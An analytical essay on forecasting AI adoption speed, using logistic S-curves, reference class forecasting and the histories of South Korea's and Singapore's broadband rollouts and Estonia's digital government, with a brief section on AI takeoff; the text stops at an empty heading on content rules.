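# Forecasting AI adoption speed from government-led broadband and digital government rollouts

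## What can past government-led rollouts tell us about how fast AI will be adopted?

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time. Most technologies diffuse because firms sell them and people find them useful, but some governments have tried to speed this up. South Korea and Singapore did so with broadband in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Estonia did so with digital identity and online public services from about 2000. In these state-led rollouts, the government set the goal and shaped the market through funding, rules or its own services, while private firms did much of the building and selling. All three countries moved unusually fast, so their experience may offer hints about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) could spread.

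AI adoption looks high when measured by employee use. Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, reported that 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), a study of the largest listed American companies, found that only 21% of them in 2025 either used AI to produce goods and services or had built it deeply into their business processes. These figures are compatible because an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts towards the 40%, even if their employer hasn't changed its processes.

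### Four stages of adoption

Online banking illustrates the stages of adoption. Coverage is the share of homes or people who could use a service if they chose to. A customer is covered once the bank offers online accounts and an internet line reaches the street. Take-up is the share who subscribe or sign up, for example by registering for an online account. Regular use means that customers come back, for instance to pay the rent every month. Absorption comes later, when work, institutions, law and security adjust. For example, the bank closes branches and retrains its clerks, and courts settle who bears the loss when a thief empties an account online.

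Years can pass before people take up a technology that is available to them, or use one they already have. *National Infocomm Strategy and Policy* (2019) reports that around 2001 Singapore's nationwide network, Singapore ONE, reached nearly 100% of households but had just over 300,000 broadband users, or around 7% of a population of about four million. Estonia's digital identity card was compulsory, so nearly everyone would eventually have one, and the state issued the first cards in January 2002. But Vassil's *Estonian e-Government Ecosystem* (2015) shows from log-file data that people hardly used the cards electronically for almost five years. A forecaster who counted cards would have judged the project a success about five years before most people used them for anything digital.

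Published statistics often blur the stages, so their definitions matter. *Broadband Korea* (Kelly, Gray and Minges, 2003), a study for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, put the share of Koreans online at 55.2% in December 2002. It counted anyone over the age of six who went online more than once a month as an internet user, which is a fairly low bar for regular use. The study also gave Korea 4 out of 4 for "sectoral absorption", but that score was based on whether schools, hospitals, firms and government offices had leased lines and web servers, which is closer to take-up by organisations. Korea scored 3 for "sophistication of use", which is nearer to absorption in the sense above because its higher levels require people to change how they do things, not merely swap post for email.

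The same distinction applies to the 21% of S&P 500 firms. AI was deeply integrated into business processes at 11% of firms in the index, and the other 10% used it in production without deep integration. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* also finds signs of a "J-curve" in the profits of the deep integrators, a pattern in which profits fall before they rise because a firm's management practices don't fit the new technology at first. This is a reason to expect absorption to lag even where use is common.

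### The S-curve

If one plots the share of adopters against time, the line usually has the shape of a stretched S, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The standard formula for it is the logistic curve:

p(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Here p(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, and exp(x) is e raised to the power x. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint t0 is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest.

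The formula follows from the assumption that new adopters appear in proportion both to the number of people who already have the technology and to the fraction of eventual adopters who have yet to start. The rate of change of p is then r × p × (1 − p/K). While p is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and adoption grows exponentially at rate r. As p approaches K, that term shrinks to zero and growth stops.

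A convenient measure of speed is the time adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, K. Adoption reaches 10% of the ceiling when the exponential term equals 9, because 1/(1 + 9) is 0.1, and this happens (ln 9)/r before the midpoint. It reaches 90% when the term equals 1/9, which happens (ln 9)/r after the midpoint. The time between them is 2(ln 9)/r, or about 4.4/r. This doesn't depend on K, so a forecaster can compare the speed of two technologies with quite different ceilings.

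Differences in r that look small can change adoption time by many years. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports an r of 0.25 per year for a logistic curve fitted to nine annual McKinsey surveys of companies from 2017 to 2025. By the rule above, adoption would take nearly 18 years to go from 10% to 90%. For agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, the paper assumes an r of 0.85, which shortens this to about five years. Both numbers are uncertain, because the surveys cover every kind of machine learning and the curve fits them loosely, and because 0.85 is a calibrated value, not an estimate from one series of data.

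The ceiling, K, is even harder to estimate. Suppose two technologies both start at 1% of the population with r at 0.8, but one levels off at 30% and the other at 90%. After two years they stand at about 4.4% and 4.7%, a gap that a survey of a thousand people could not detect, because K has almost no effect on observed adoption in the growth equation when p is small. After six years they stand at 24% and 52%.

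*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that even noise-free early data can contain no information about where an S-shaped curve will level off, because some of these curves grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling. Early adopters may also behave differently from the majority who follow, which makes them a poor guide. In practice, fits to early data tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes the same tendency for the fitted curve to flatten as early and as low as the procedure permits. A curve fitted in 2023, when 20% of US employees used AI at work, would therefore have tended to flatten near 40%, a level the actual share reached two years later.

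Forecasting adoption gets easier late in a rollout, though not trivial. Korea had 7.8 million broadband subscribers in 2001, then 10.4, 11.2, 11.9 and 12.2 million in the following four years, according to ministry figures published by the ITU. In 2002 the former monopoly Korea Telecom expected a national total of 11.9 million by 2003, according to ITU News' *The Republic Korea* (2002), but the country didn't reach that total until 2004. The adoption ceiling also depends on the unit of measurement. Korean adoption was flattening at around 25 subscriptions per 100 inhabitants, but one subscription serves a whole household, and more than half of all households already had broadband by 2002.

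According to Sandberg and colleagues, knowledge from outside the data helps most. In each of 500 simulation runs, they drew five noisy points from the early part of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, then estimated the ceiling. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it. The range of ceilings they allowed, 0 to 2, was centred on the right answer, which made the test easier. For a new technology, the natural source for a growth rate is the record of earlier technologies.

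### Forecasting from a reference class

The formal version of this idea comes from psychology. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) distinguished what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what they know about how similar cases turned out. People rely on the details of the case and neglect the record of similar ones. The remedy is to take a starting estimate from a set of past cases, called a reference class. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turned this into a procedure in which planners choose a class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

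Flyvbjerg retells a story from Kahneman that shows what the method can do. A team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it would need between 18 and 30 months. Somebody then asked the curriculum expert on the team how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the rest had finished in under seven years. The expert had known this but ignored it when making the forecast. The team finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

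The weak point of reference class forecasting is the choice of class, which determines much of the forecast before the forecaster looks at any data about AI. In Kahneman and Tversky's example, a publisher predicting a novel's sales can look at the same author's books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class gives the best statistics but the loosest comparison. The candidate classes for AI differ much more. Major twentieth-century technologies took decades to become widespread, by Anthropic's summary, whereas the early internet suggests years. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* gives a harsher example, in which extrapolating technological progress from the eighteenth century into the nineteenth would have missed the industrial revolution.

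Kahneman and Tversky suggest a partial solution, which is to compare a different quantity. The costs of two development projects in different industries may not be comparable, but the percentages by which they went over budget are. Similarly, we can compare how many years broadband and chatbots take to go from 10% to 90% of their adoption ceilings, which is more informative than comparing the number of broadband lines with the number of chatbot accounts.

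### State-led rollouts as the class

The argument for using state-led rollouts is that they show how fast a country can adopt a technology when its government pushes for it. An average over all countries includes governments that did nothing. Korea is an especially useful case because it wasn't rich. Some fifty economies had a higher income per head, and Kelly and colleagues concluded that low income need not hold a country back.

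However, three cases are too few for Flyvbjerg's method, which needs enough projects to form a meaningful distribution. Worse, people talk about these countries because they succeeded. Governments that tried the same things and failed are missing from the reference class, so its average will be too fast.

Broadband needed cables, exchange equipment and modems in people's homes. AI, as Anthropic notes, runs on digital infrastructure that already exists, and its users need only type or speak. Past rollouts therefore probably understate how quickly AI can reach people. It's less clear that AI will be absorbed faster, because procedures, laws and habits are slow to change. Past rollouts seem more relevant to that stage, but they are the famous successes, so their pace is probably close to a best case rather than typical.

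### The three countries

South Korea had 47.7 million people in 2001 and an income of $9,400 per head, well below that of Singapore, Hong Kong or Taiwan. Its government offered cheap loans for building networks and graded apartment blocks by the speed of their connections. By the end of 2002 the country had the highest broadband penetration in the world.

Singapore was small and rich, with 4.1 million people on 682 square kilometres and an income of $24,740 per head in 2001. The government backed a nationwide broadband network early, as part of a series of plans for an "intelligent island". ITU's *Singapore Case Study* reports that 42% of households had internet access at the end of 1999, which was the highest share anywhere according to the government's figures.

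Estonia had about 1.4 million people in 2000 and was by far the poorest of the three. The World Bank series in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita for Estonia* puts its output per head at about $4,500 in 2001, less than half of Korea's and under a fifth of Singapore's. Estonia adopted online government as a long-term strategy in 1998, when its output per head was below the Latin American average, according to *E-government as a development strategy* (2024).

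### Takeoff

Flyvbjerg concedes that a forecast from past cases may miss outcomes that have no precedent. The unprecedented outcome that most worries AI forecasters is a takeoff, a period in which AI capabilities improve much faster than before, largely because AI does the research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains the mechanism in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, but further improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

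A widely used measure of takeoff speed, from a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. This measures what AI can do, and *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* accordingly separates a capabilities takeoff from an impact takeoff, which depends much more on bottlenecks and deployment decisions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defines takeoff by how quickly world output starts to double. That definition already includes adoption, because output rises only once the economy puts AI to work.

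AI capabilities could grow much faster than organisations can absorb them. Under one assumption about how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do all such tasks, the compute-centric framework gives about a 40% chance that capabilities go from 20% to 100% in under a year, and about a 70% chance that they do so in under three. An organisational change with an r of 0.85, the fast value above, still needs about five years to get from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Slow absorption would delay the economic gains and leave courts, regulators and security staff with procedures suited to much weaker systems than those the quickest adopters, including hostile ones, already had.

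## How did South Korea get broadband into most homes so quickly?

Most Korean homes got broadband through a telephone line they already had. According to Kelly and colleagues, the share of households with a telephone rose from 21% in 1980 to 90% in 1990. In the 1970s, families had to join waiting lists for telephones, and the backlog became a social problem. In 1982 the government moved the telephone service from its communications ministry to a separate company, Korea Telecom, and pursued a policy of one telephone per family. Telecommunications rose from under 3% of national investment in the 1970s to as much as 7% in the 1980s. The government also pushed for a Korean-made telephone exchange because imported ones were limiting capacity.

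The finished network happened to suit ADSL (asymmetric digital subscriber line), a technology that carries internet traffic over copper telephone wire. It uses higher frequencies than voice calls, so people can talk and browse at the same time. The signal fades with distance, so ADSL works best within about four kilometres of the telephone exchange. In Korea, 95% of customers lived within that range, at an average distance of 2.2 kilometres.

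How fast the rollout looks therefore depends on the starting date. Broadband reached about half of homes within four years of the first commercial service, but roughly twenty years after the telephone drive began. A country without telephone lines already in place couldn't have matched the four-year pace.

### From 14,000 subscribers to 10 million

Thrunet, which sold internet access over cable-television networks, launched Korea's first home broadband service in July 1998. Hanaro Telecom, a new rival to Korea Telecom, began selling broadband in four cities in April 1999, and Korea Telecom launched its own ADSL service that June. Growth was slow for about a year and then very fast. *A Comparative Study of Broadband in Asia* (Aizu, 2002) gives the subscriber numbers for the early years and a count of the internet cafés where many Koreans first used a fast connection. *The Political Economies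 of Broadband Development in Korea and Japan* (Kushida and Oh, 2007) gives the figures for 2000 and 2002.

| Year | Broadband subscribers, year end | Internet cafés | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | none | 100 | Hanaro founded; financial crisis |
| 1998 | 14,000 | 3,600 | Thrunet launches cable internet |
| 1999 | 380,000 | 13,627 | Hanaro and Korea Telecom enter |
| 2000 | 3.9 million | 18,406 | Broadband connections reach every telephone call area |
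| 2001 | 7.8 million | 18,756 | Price war continues |
| 2002 | 10.4 million | no figure | Government sells its last Korea Telecom shares |

Estimates of how many homes had broadband differ. In their ITU study, Kelly and colleagues put 43% of households on broadband in March 2002, but they also say that Korea passed 50% during 2001. Aizu's figure for April 2002 is almost half. Kelly also co-wrote *Building broadband* (Kim, Kelly and Raja, 2010), a World Bank report that has the share rising from 27% to 69% between 2000 and 2002. Part of the disagreement probably comes from dividing all subscriptions, including those of businesses, by the number of households. A fair estimate seems to be near half of households in the spring of 2002 and about two-thirds by the end of the year. By early 2005 Korea had 12.2 million subscriptions, equal to roughly three-quarters of the number of households.

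Korea's yearly broadband figures look like an ordinary S-curve on a short timescale. The country added fewer than 0.4 million subscribers in 1999, 3.9 million in 2001 and, by Kushida and Oh's count, about 1.2 million in 2003. Kim and colleagues say instead that Korea defied the S-curve, because it reached a high level much sooner than expected.

South Korea reached its first two-thirds of homes extremely fast, and its growth after that was fairly ordinary. It had 16 million fixed broadband subscribers by June 2009, or 94% of households by the World Bank report's count. Subscriptions took more than seven years to go from 10% to 90% of that total, which implies a growth rate r of about 0.6 a year. Measured against the lower early-2005 total, the same climb took a little over three years, from the spring of 2000 to the middle of 2003. That gives an r of about 1.35, which is faster than the 0.85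 in the agentic AI forecast, but subscriptions kept growing after early 2005.

### What the government paid for

The government first built a backbone, the high-capacity network that links cities, under its 1995 Korea Information Infrastructure plan. K-Developedia's *Building a Digital Nation*, a Korean account of the country's development policies, puts the plan's cost at 811.4 billion won, about $600 million at the 2001 exchange rate. In the first stage, from 1995 to 1997, the government laid fibre to 80 locations and spent 175.5 billion won. About 15,000 public institutions got broadband from this network at 40–50% below private prices. By 2000 all 144 of the country's telephone call areas had a broadband connection, so private firms only had to build the lines from there to the customer.

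Kelly and colleagues report that the government then lent network operators $77 million at very low interest in 1999 and 2000, and that the 2000 loans required firms to invest in less densely populated areas. Lending grew later, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, counts $1.76 billion in low-cost loans between 2000 and 2005.

From 2000 the government also graded apartment buildings by their internet wiring. A first-class certificate meant connections above 100 megabits per second, second-class meant 10 to 100, and third-class meant 10. The scheme cost the state very little, and it worked because building owners had come to think that flats with good wiring were worth more. But the certificates covered new buildings, and most subscribers in 2000 and 2001 must have lived in existing ones, so the scheme can't explain much of the surge in those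 years.

The government also tried to increase demand. It trained more than 8.1 million people to use computers and the internet between 2000 and 2002, including elderly people, soldiers and prisoners. Housewives could take a 20-hour course for about $30, and according to ITIF 70,000 women signed up in the first ten days. Another scheme leased 50,000 computers to low-income families, with five years of free broadband. These programmes mostly helped people who would otherwise have come online late or never, so they probably raised the final level of adoption more than they sped up its early growth.

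#### How much of it was public money?

Estimates of what the state spent differ by a factor of about thirty. Kelly and colleagues write that the government allocated 32 trillion won, or $24 billion, to the backbone, and ITIF also gives $24 billion as government spending. This can't all have been public money, because the government's entire information technology budget in 2001 was $1.1 billion. A budget table in the ITU study adds up to about $920 million for high-speed internet infrastructure from 1996 to 2002. The $24 billion probably combines public and private investment.

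The World Bank report's more believable breakdown puts government funding at $806 million, or 2.5% of the $32.5 billion invested in broadband between 1995 and 2005. The public share fell from 8.7% in 1995–97 to 3.8% in 1998–2000 and 1.6% after that. Kim and colleagues describe the government money as seed funding.

The 2.5% is probably a little low. It seems to exclude the loans, which made up about 11% of the $16.3 billion in public and private money that ITIF counts for access networks. But firms had to repay the loans, so the subsidy was only the interest they saved. The 2.5% also presumably counts Korea Telecom's investment as private, although the government owned part of the company until May 2002. On the other hand, some of the public money came from the industry itself. The government's main information technology fund held $7.8 billion between 1993 and 2002, and almost half came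 from the private sector, for instance through charges on operators' revenue. By any of these counts, companies paid for most of the network.

### Why Korea Telecom had to sell ADSL

Hanaro started out as a telephone company. The government licensed it in 1997 to compete with Korea Telecom for local calls, which was a bad market to enter. Nearly everyone who wanted a telephone already had one from Korea Telecom. Customers who switched couldn't keep their number and faced higher charges if they later went back. Korea Telecom also didn't have to rent its lines to competitors until 2002, when Korea introduced that requirement, called local loop unbundling. In 2001, Korea Telecom still had 96.9% of local telephone subscribers.

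However, Korea Telecom wasn't selling fast internet access to homes. It had invested heavily in ISDN (integrated services digital network), an older and much slower way of sending data over dialled telephone connections, and it earned good money from leasing dedicated lines to businesses. ADSL would have taken customers from both. Telephone companies in other countries had the same worry and tended to introduce ADSL slowly or price it high. Hanaro therefore chose to sell ADSL, which Korea Telecom had a reason not to offer.

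Hanaro also needed a way into people's homes, and Korea's housing made this easier. More than 40% of Koreans lived in high-rise flats, usually in complexes of a few hundred to a few thousand homes. The telephone wiring inside a complex belonged to the developer or the residents, not to Korea Telecom. According to Aizu, Hanaro signed one contract with the whole complex and brought in a high-speed line from another supplier, such as a subsidiary of the electricity company. It then connected that line to the building's telephone wires, using equipment that in most countries sits inside the incumbent's exchange. Korea Telecom could not block this. Kim and colleagues give some of the credit to unbundling rules, but their own list of regulations dates those rules to 2002, after millions of homes had signed up.

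Korea Telecom dropped ISDN as its data strategy, entered the ADSL market two months after Hanaro's launch, and had 800,000 ADSL customers in less than a year. Average revenue per ADSL customer was seven times that from local and long-distance calls, and the investment paid for itself in a little over a year. The company could have switched earlier, but apparently did so only because of competition.

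Low barriers to entry also helped. From 1997 to 2005 the ministry classed broadband as a "value-added service", which made it easier for companies to enter the market, and it regulated prices only from 2005. By October 2001 seven companies were selling broadband. Cable firms, which had started first, fell behind. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the regulatory burden on cable operators, which prevented national cable companies from emerging. Thrunet had to work with 74 of the 77 regional operators to offer its service.

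#### The falling cost of a line

Korea Telecom paid $574 per line for ADSL equipment in 1999 and $132 in 2001, a fall of 77%. Subscribers paid around $30 a month, so covering the equipment alone took about nineteen months of fees in 1999 and less than five in 2001. Larger orders brought the price down, and so did domestic manufacturers such as Samsung, which wanted to establish themselves in the ADSL market and then export. Cheaper lines let the operators charge less, which brought in more subscribers and led to larger orders.

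The competition helped create this feedback loop. With a single cautious seller, orders would have grown more slowly, and equipment prices would probably have fallen later.

Korean households got some of the cheapest broadband in the world partly because the companies selling it were losing money, and investors bore much of the cost. Korea Telecom and one of the mobile operators were the only telecommunications companies with their own networks to make a profit in 2001. Thrunet and Onse, the third and fourth largest broadband providers, went into receivership in 2003, and Hanaro was in serious financial trouble. The companies offered similar services and had competed for subscribers with low prices and heavy marketing.

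#### Thirty hours a month

For households with a dial-up connection, the low flat price changed the arithmetic. A local call cost 39 won for every three minutes at peak times, so an hour online cost 20 × 39 = 780 won in call charges. The entry-level ADSL subscription cost 30,000 won a month, or about $23, however long people stayed online. Call charges alone would reach 30,000 won after about 38 hours. Kelly and colleagues put the break-even point at 30 hours, which makes sense if the dial-up provider's own fee was around 6,600 won a month:

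30 hours × 780 won + 6,600 won = 30,000 won

The average Korean internet user spent about 40 hours a month online. At peak rates, dial-up would have cost that person about 37,800 won, a quarter more than ADSL.

People who went online off-peak saved less, because 39 won then bought 4.3 minutes. An hour cost them about 544 won, which raised the break-even point to 43 hours, so an average user who stuck to off-peak hours wouldn't have saved any money by switching. They would still have got a much faster connection, a telephone that worked while they were online, and extra hours at no charge. People who played online games probably cared most about the free extra hours.

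### What people wanted it for

Many Koreans first used broadband in a "PC bang", an internet café designed for gaming. According to Aizu, the founders of the first PC bangs were people whom the big electronics companies had laid off in the financial crisis and owners of small software firms that had gone bankrupt. The cafés needed fast lines and could get them cheaply. The first stage of the national fibre network was ready in 1997, just as the economy collapsed, so there was a lot of capacity and very little demand. Suppliers of leased lines cut prices sharply to win customers.

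South Korea had 100 internet cafés in 1997 and more than 13,000 two years later, when only 380,000 people subscribed to broadband. Young men came to play StarCraft and Lineage, office workers to check private email, and students to do homework. People got used to the speed and wanted it at home. The cafés boomed about a year before home connections did, which fits the view that they created some of the demand.

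Schoolwork gave parents another reason to subscribe. The government had connected all state schools by the end of 2000, and teachers began to set homework that needed the internet. Aizu says parents saw a fast connection as an advantage for their children and would rather have them play and study at home than in a café. Online share trading was also popular, making up 67% of stock market transactions by 2002.

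Aizu also mentions a national temperament, such as impatience and a wish to have what the neighbours have, as do Kelly and colleagues. This may be true, but it doesn't explain the timing, since Koreans were presumably just as impatient in 1996, when hardly any of them were on the internet.

#### Waiting for the internet to be in Korean

In 1996 internet content was mostly in English, which most Koreans could not read, and it was hard to navigate. The country had 0.7 million internet users that year, while 1.7 million people subscribed to Korean online services, closed networks with their own content in Korean. As Korean websites multiplied, people moved to the internet, and most of the old online services became websites.

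The web portal Daum, for example, launched a free web-based email service in 1997, when the closed networks were slow to offer anything similar. Daum grew from 5.7 million users at the end of 1999 to 19.6 million at the end of 2002, when around 90% of Korean internet users logged on to it. The country's ten most visited sites were all in Korean. Kelly and colleagues compare the Korean internet to one big intranet because most people rarely left it.

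The most quoted statistic about Korea exaggerates how quickly Koreans went online. Kelly and colleagues say that internet use rose from 1.6% of the population to 55.2% in the five years to the end of 2002. The official figures in Aizu's paper are 1.6% for 1996 and 3.6% for 1997, so the rise took six years. More importantly, up to 5% of Koreans were already online in 1996, counting users of closed networks. Some of the later growth came from people who already had a computer and modem, were used to going online, and switched to the internet once it had something to read. The growth was still remarkable, but it started from a larger base than 1.6%.

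It also suggests that a forecaster can mistake a missing complement for a lack of interest. Anyone who looked only at internet use in 1996 would have concluded that Koreans were slow adopters, when the obstacle was a lack of Korean-language content.

### Policy or competition?

Researchers disagree about what made the rollout fast. K-Developedia gives the government the largest role. The best evidence for this view is that the government acted early and kept investing when money was short. It set up a dedicated ministry in 1994 and published the backbone plan in 1995. Its spending on information technology programmes more than tripled, from $132 million in 1996 to $473 million in 1999, while the terms of an International Monetary Fund rescue forced cuts elsewhere. Its influence may also have extended beyond its spending. One business manager told the ITU team, "It is part of our business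 culture to listen to the government."

Aizu makes the strongest case on the other side. He visited Korea six times between 1998 and 2002. In 1998, he says, almost everybody he met, including ministry officials, insisted that no one had planned or even predicted the boom. By 2002, officials were naming their own policies as one of the biggest reasons for it. I would put more weight on the 1998 conversations, because what people say before a success becomes famous is usually more reliable than what they say afterwards.

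 Aizu adds that the one thing officials did take pride in was having removed barriers to competition.

Two shorter studies also point to competition. *An empirical study on broadband Internet diffusion in Korea* (2003), a master's thesis, attributes the jump in subscribers to intense competition. *The Growth of Broadband Internet Connections in South Korea* considers the matching of supply and demand the most important factor, and argues that competition between separate networks led to good service at a low fixed price.

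Kushida and Oh think that accounts crediting the market tend to omit the many new rules the government wrote, while accounts crediting the state tend to list programmes and results without showing how one led to the other. They call what happened "strategic liberalization", meaning that the government encouraged competition to reach a particular goal. For example, the government created the opening for Hanaro, but the effect on households came entirely from the price war that followed.

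Competition seems to have been partly a result of policy, since the government decided to let rivals in. The evidence that this decision sped up adoption is stronger than the evidence that government spending did. The $77 million in government loans in 1999 and 2000 was about 1% of the roughly $7 billion that went into broadband between 1998 and 2000. Mass training and building certificates began only in 2000, the year subscriptions rose tenfold, so they can hardly have started the boom, though they may have widened it.

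The effect of the government's backbone network is the hardest to judge. The network was in place before the boom, and without it private firms might have stayed in the big cities, where Hanaro began. But the government connected every call area, so there is no unconnected part of Korea to compare with the rest. Even Aizu accepts that the early fibre network had an effect, and the excess capacity he calls an accident came partly from a network the state had planned.

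Some of Korea's speed was also luck. Apartment residents happened to own their telephone wiring, and a financial crisis made fast lines cheap just as thousands of laid-off workers were looking for a business to start. To judge whether another country could move as fast, a forecaster should probably ask whether a new company can reach customers without the incumbent's permission before asking how much the government plans to spend. Singapore's experience supports this, because its government pushed broadband at least as hard, but there was much less competition and few people signed up.

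## Why did Singapore build its network years before most people used it?

Singapore's government built a national broadband network early because it expected private companies to wait for each other. Nobody would develop video lessons or online shops for a network that didn't exist, and customers wouldn't pay for a network without such services. Foo, an official at the telecommunications regulator, called this a vicious cycle in *Singapore ONE, Pioneering the 21st Century* (1997), and said the government would break it by paying part of the cost of building and running the network until there were enough services for it to cover its costs. The market seemed unlikely to break the cycle unaided. SingTel, the telephone company, had been privatised in 1993 and would build only where it saw a profit, and Singapore Cable Vision, the cable company, was concentrating on television.

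Officials also saw broadband as a way to keep Singapore competitive. In *Agreement Signing Ceremony to Form Singapore ONE Infrastructure Consortium*, Teo (1996), the regulator's chairman, compared broadband with the airport and the seaport, which Singapore kept expanding to stay ahead of its rivals.

### Covering the island in under three years

The government announced the network, Singapore ONE ("One Network for Everyone"), in June 1996. A consortium owned the core that linked the parts of the network together. SingTel and Singapore Cable Vision each held 30% of the consortium, and a company owned by the regulator held the other 40%. The government also promised to be an early customer by putting public services on the network.

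According to Teo, the consortium planned to spend only S$20 million over two years. It could spend so little because most of the wires into people's homes already existed or were being laid. SingTel could run ADSL over its telephone lines, and Singapore Cable Vision was laying television cable, with a target of 750,000 homes by 1998. As in Korea, the new network looked quick to build because it used an earlier one.

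Singapore ONE began as a pilot with 400 households in June 1997, and commercial service followed in June 1998. In March 1999, the head of the National Computer Board reported that 98% of homes could get it (Yap, 1999, *Opening Address*). The network had about 55,000 users, roughly one person in seventy.

### How long homes took to sign up

Household surveys by the Infocomm Development Authority (IDA), the agency that regulated and promoted the infocomm industry, are the best record of take-up. IDA's *Annual Survey on Infocomm Usage in Households and by Individuals for 2003* (2004) covers broadband from 1999 to 2003. IDA's *2006 Annual Survey on Infocomm Usage in Households and by Individuals* gives the share of homes with any internet connection, including dial-up. That share is an upper limit on broadband take-up in years without a broadband figure. The 2012 row comes from IDA's *Annual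 Survey on Infocomm Usage in Households and by Individuals for 2012* (2013), which left out households made up entirely of foreigners.

| Year | Homes with any internet | Homes with broadband | Broadband as a share of online homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 42% | 3% | 7% |
| 2000 | 50% | 8% | 16% |
| 2001 | 57% | 18% | 31% |
| 2002 | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| 2003 | 65% | 40% | 61% |
| 2004 | 65% | no figure | |
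| 2005 | 66% | about 50% (estimate) | about 75% |
| 2006 | 71% | no figure | |
| 2008 | no figure | 70–80% (estimate) | |
| 2012 | 84% | 84% | nearly all |

*Infocomm Usage by Households and Individuals 2000–2005* (Lee, 2006) reports 162 residential broadband subscribers per 1,000 residents, which is the basis for the 2005 estimate. With about 3.5 million residents and 1.1 million households, that is roughly one subscription for every two homes. The 2008 estimate is less certain because it comes from a smooth curve between the 2005 and 2012 values.

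Official figures for the later years look higher because they divide residential subscriptions by households, and from April 2007 the subscriptions included some mobile plans. ITU's *Singapore Background Paper* (2007) puts this "household broadband penetration" at 74.4% in September 2007, and by January 2009 it had reached 102.1%. IDA cautions in *Telecom statistics 2008 July to December* that the measure doesn't show the share of homes with broadband. Siew (2009) pointed out in *Singapore's broadband penetration past 100 per cent* that many homes still had no connection.

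Singapore took about seven years from the commercial launch to get broadband into half its homes, while Korea took about four. Singapore took roughly eight years to go from 10% to 90% of its adoption ceiling, if that ceiling was 84%. That is not much longer than Korea took, but the similar totals hide Korea's faster start, since it made most of its gains early.

The Singapore series also shows the risk of extrapolation. Even if a forecaster in 2003 had known that the ceiling would be 84%, a logistic curve through the 1999 and 2003 figures, with an annual growth rate (r) of about 0.8, would have predicted broadband in 68% of homes in 2005. That was impossible, because only 66% of homes had any internet connection that year. Home computer ownership had stalled at 74% from 2003 to 2005, and the pool of homes that could still adopt broadband was shrinking.

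#### A target the government beat by a wide margin

Singapore's prime minister had set a goal of 400,000 broadband users by the end of 2001. In *Broadband Has Come Of Age*, IDA chairman Lam (2002) announced that the country had reached 950,000 by November 2001. The figure was based on a survey of 3,000 people, in which 92% of broadband users used it at least two days a week.

Yet *National Infocomm Strategy and Policy* gives a count of just over 300,000 users for June 2001. The number can't have tripled in five months, so the two counts must have measured different things. The 950,000 were people aged ten and over who used broadband anywhere, half of them business users. Fewer than one home in five had a connection.

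ClickZ's *Singapore's Broadband Adoption On The Rise* reports the research firm NetValue's estimate that about 71,000 homes, or around 7% of the total, had broadband in March 2002. That is less than half the number implied by IDA's surveys. Some survey respondents may have described an ordinary connection as broadband, or NetValue may have missed homes. If NetValue was right, the gap between coverage and take-up was even wider than the table shows.

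### Why most online homes stayed on dial-up

In 2000 half of Singapore's homes were online, but only one in six of those had broadband. The rest had a computer, some idea of how to use it and a reason to go online, and nearly all could have ordered a faster line. So a shortage of computers or skills can't explain the early gap, though it mattered later. A lack of publicity can't explain it either, because a press release for the launch describes a nine-day festival with roadshows and free access in libraries (IMDA, 1998). Most online households without broadband didn't think it was worth the extra money.

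#### Price and competition

Broadband take-up rose as more access providers entered the market and prices fell. According to Lam, Singapore had two providers in 1998 and twelve by April 2002, and prices fell by 80% in the last two of those years. The share of homes with broadband rose from 8% in 2000 to 24% in 2002 and 40% in 2003. In IDA's *Survey on Broadband Users in Singapore 2001*, 71% of internet users considered S$30 or less the most reasonable price for unlimited use.

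Singapore had twelve providers, but competition was weaker than that number suggests. SingTel and Singapore Cable Vision owned the only two networks that reached most homes, and both were shareholders in the consortium that ran the core. Singapore Cable Vision also relied on a leased link to SingTel's internet exchange, and when customers complained about slow cable modems in 2000, IDA (2000) traced the problem partly to that link's capacity. In 2005, IDA still described competition as "limited" to the ADSL and cable networks. In Korea, several companies competed for the same apartment blocks and cut prices sooner.

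But a low price wasn't enough by itself. In 1988 the government began piloting Teleview, a service that delivered news, banking and games over the telephone line for the equivalent of about $5.50 a month plus small usage charges. People were slow to adopt it despite heavy promotion.

#### Few services that needed a fast line

Foo's plans for Singapore ONE included video calls with government officials, electronic libraries and virtual bookshops. Companies and agencies had produced about 150 services by March 1999 and more than 200 by mid-2001. But in a 2002 IDA survey, 94% of broadband users had used their connection for email, 54% for finding information and 21% for online games. Email works well on dial-up, whereas Korea's gamers had an obvious use for a faster connection.

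Singaporeans also used many foreign websites, which a fast line at home could only partly speed up. Readers commenting on Siew's 2009 article complained that YouTube was slow in the evenings on a 10-megabit connection, and one contrasted this with Korea and Japan, where people mostly browse domestic sites because of language. These complaints are anecdotal, but they describe a real limit on what a national network could offer.

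#### Content rules

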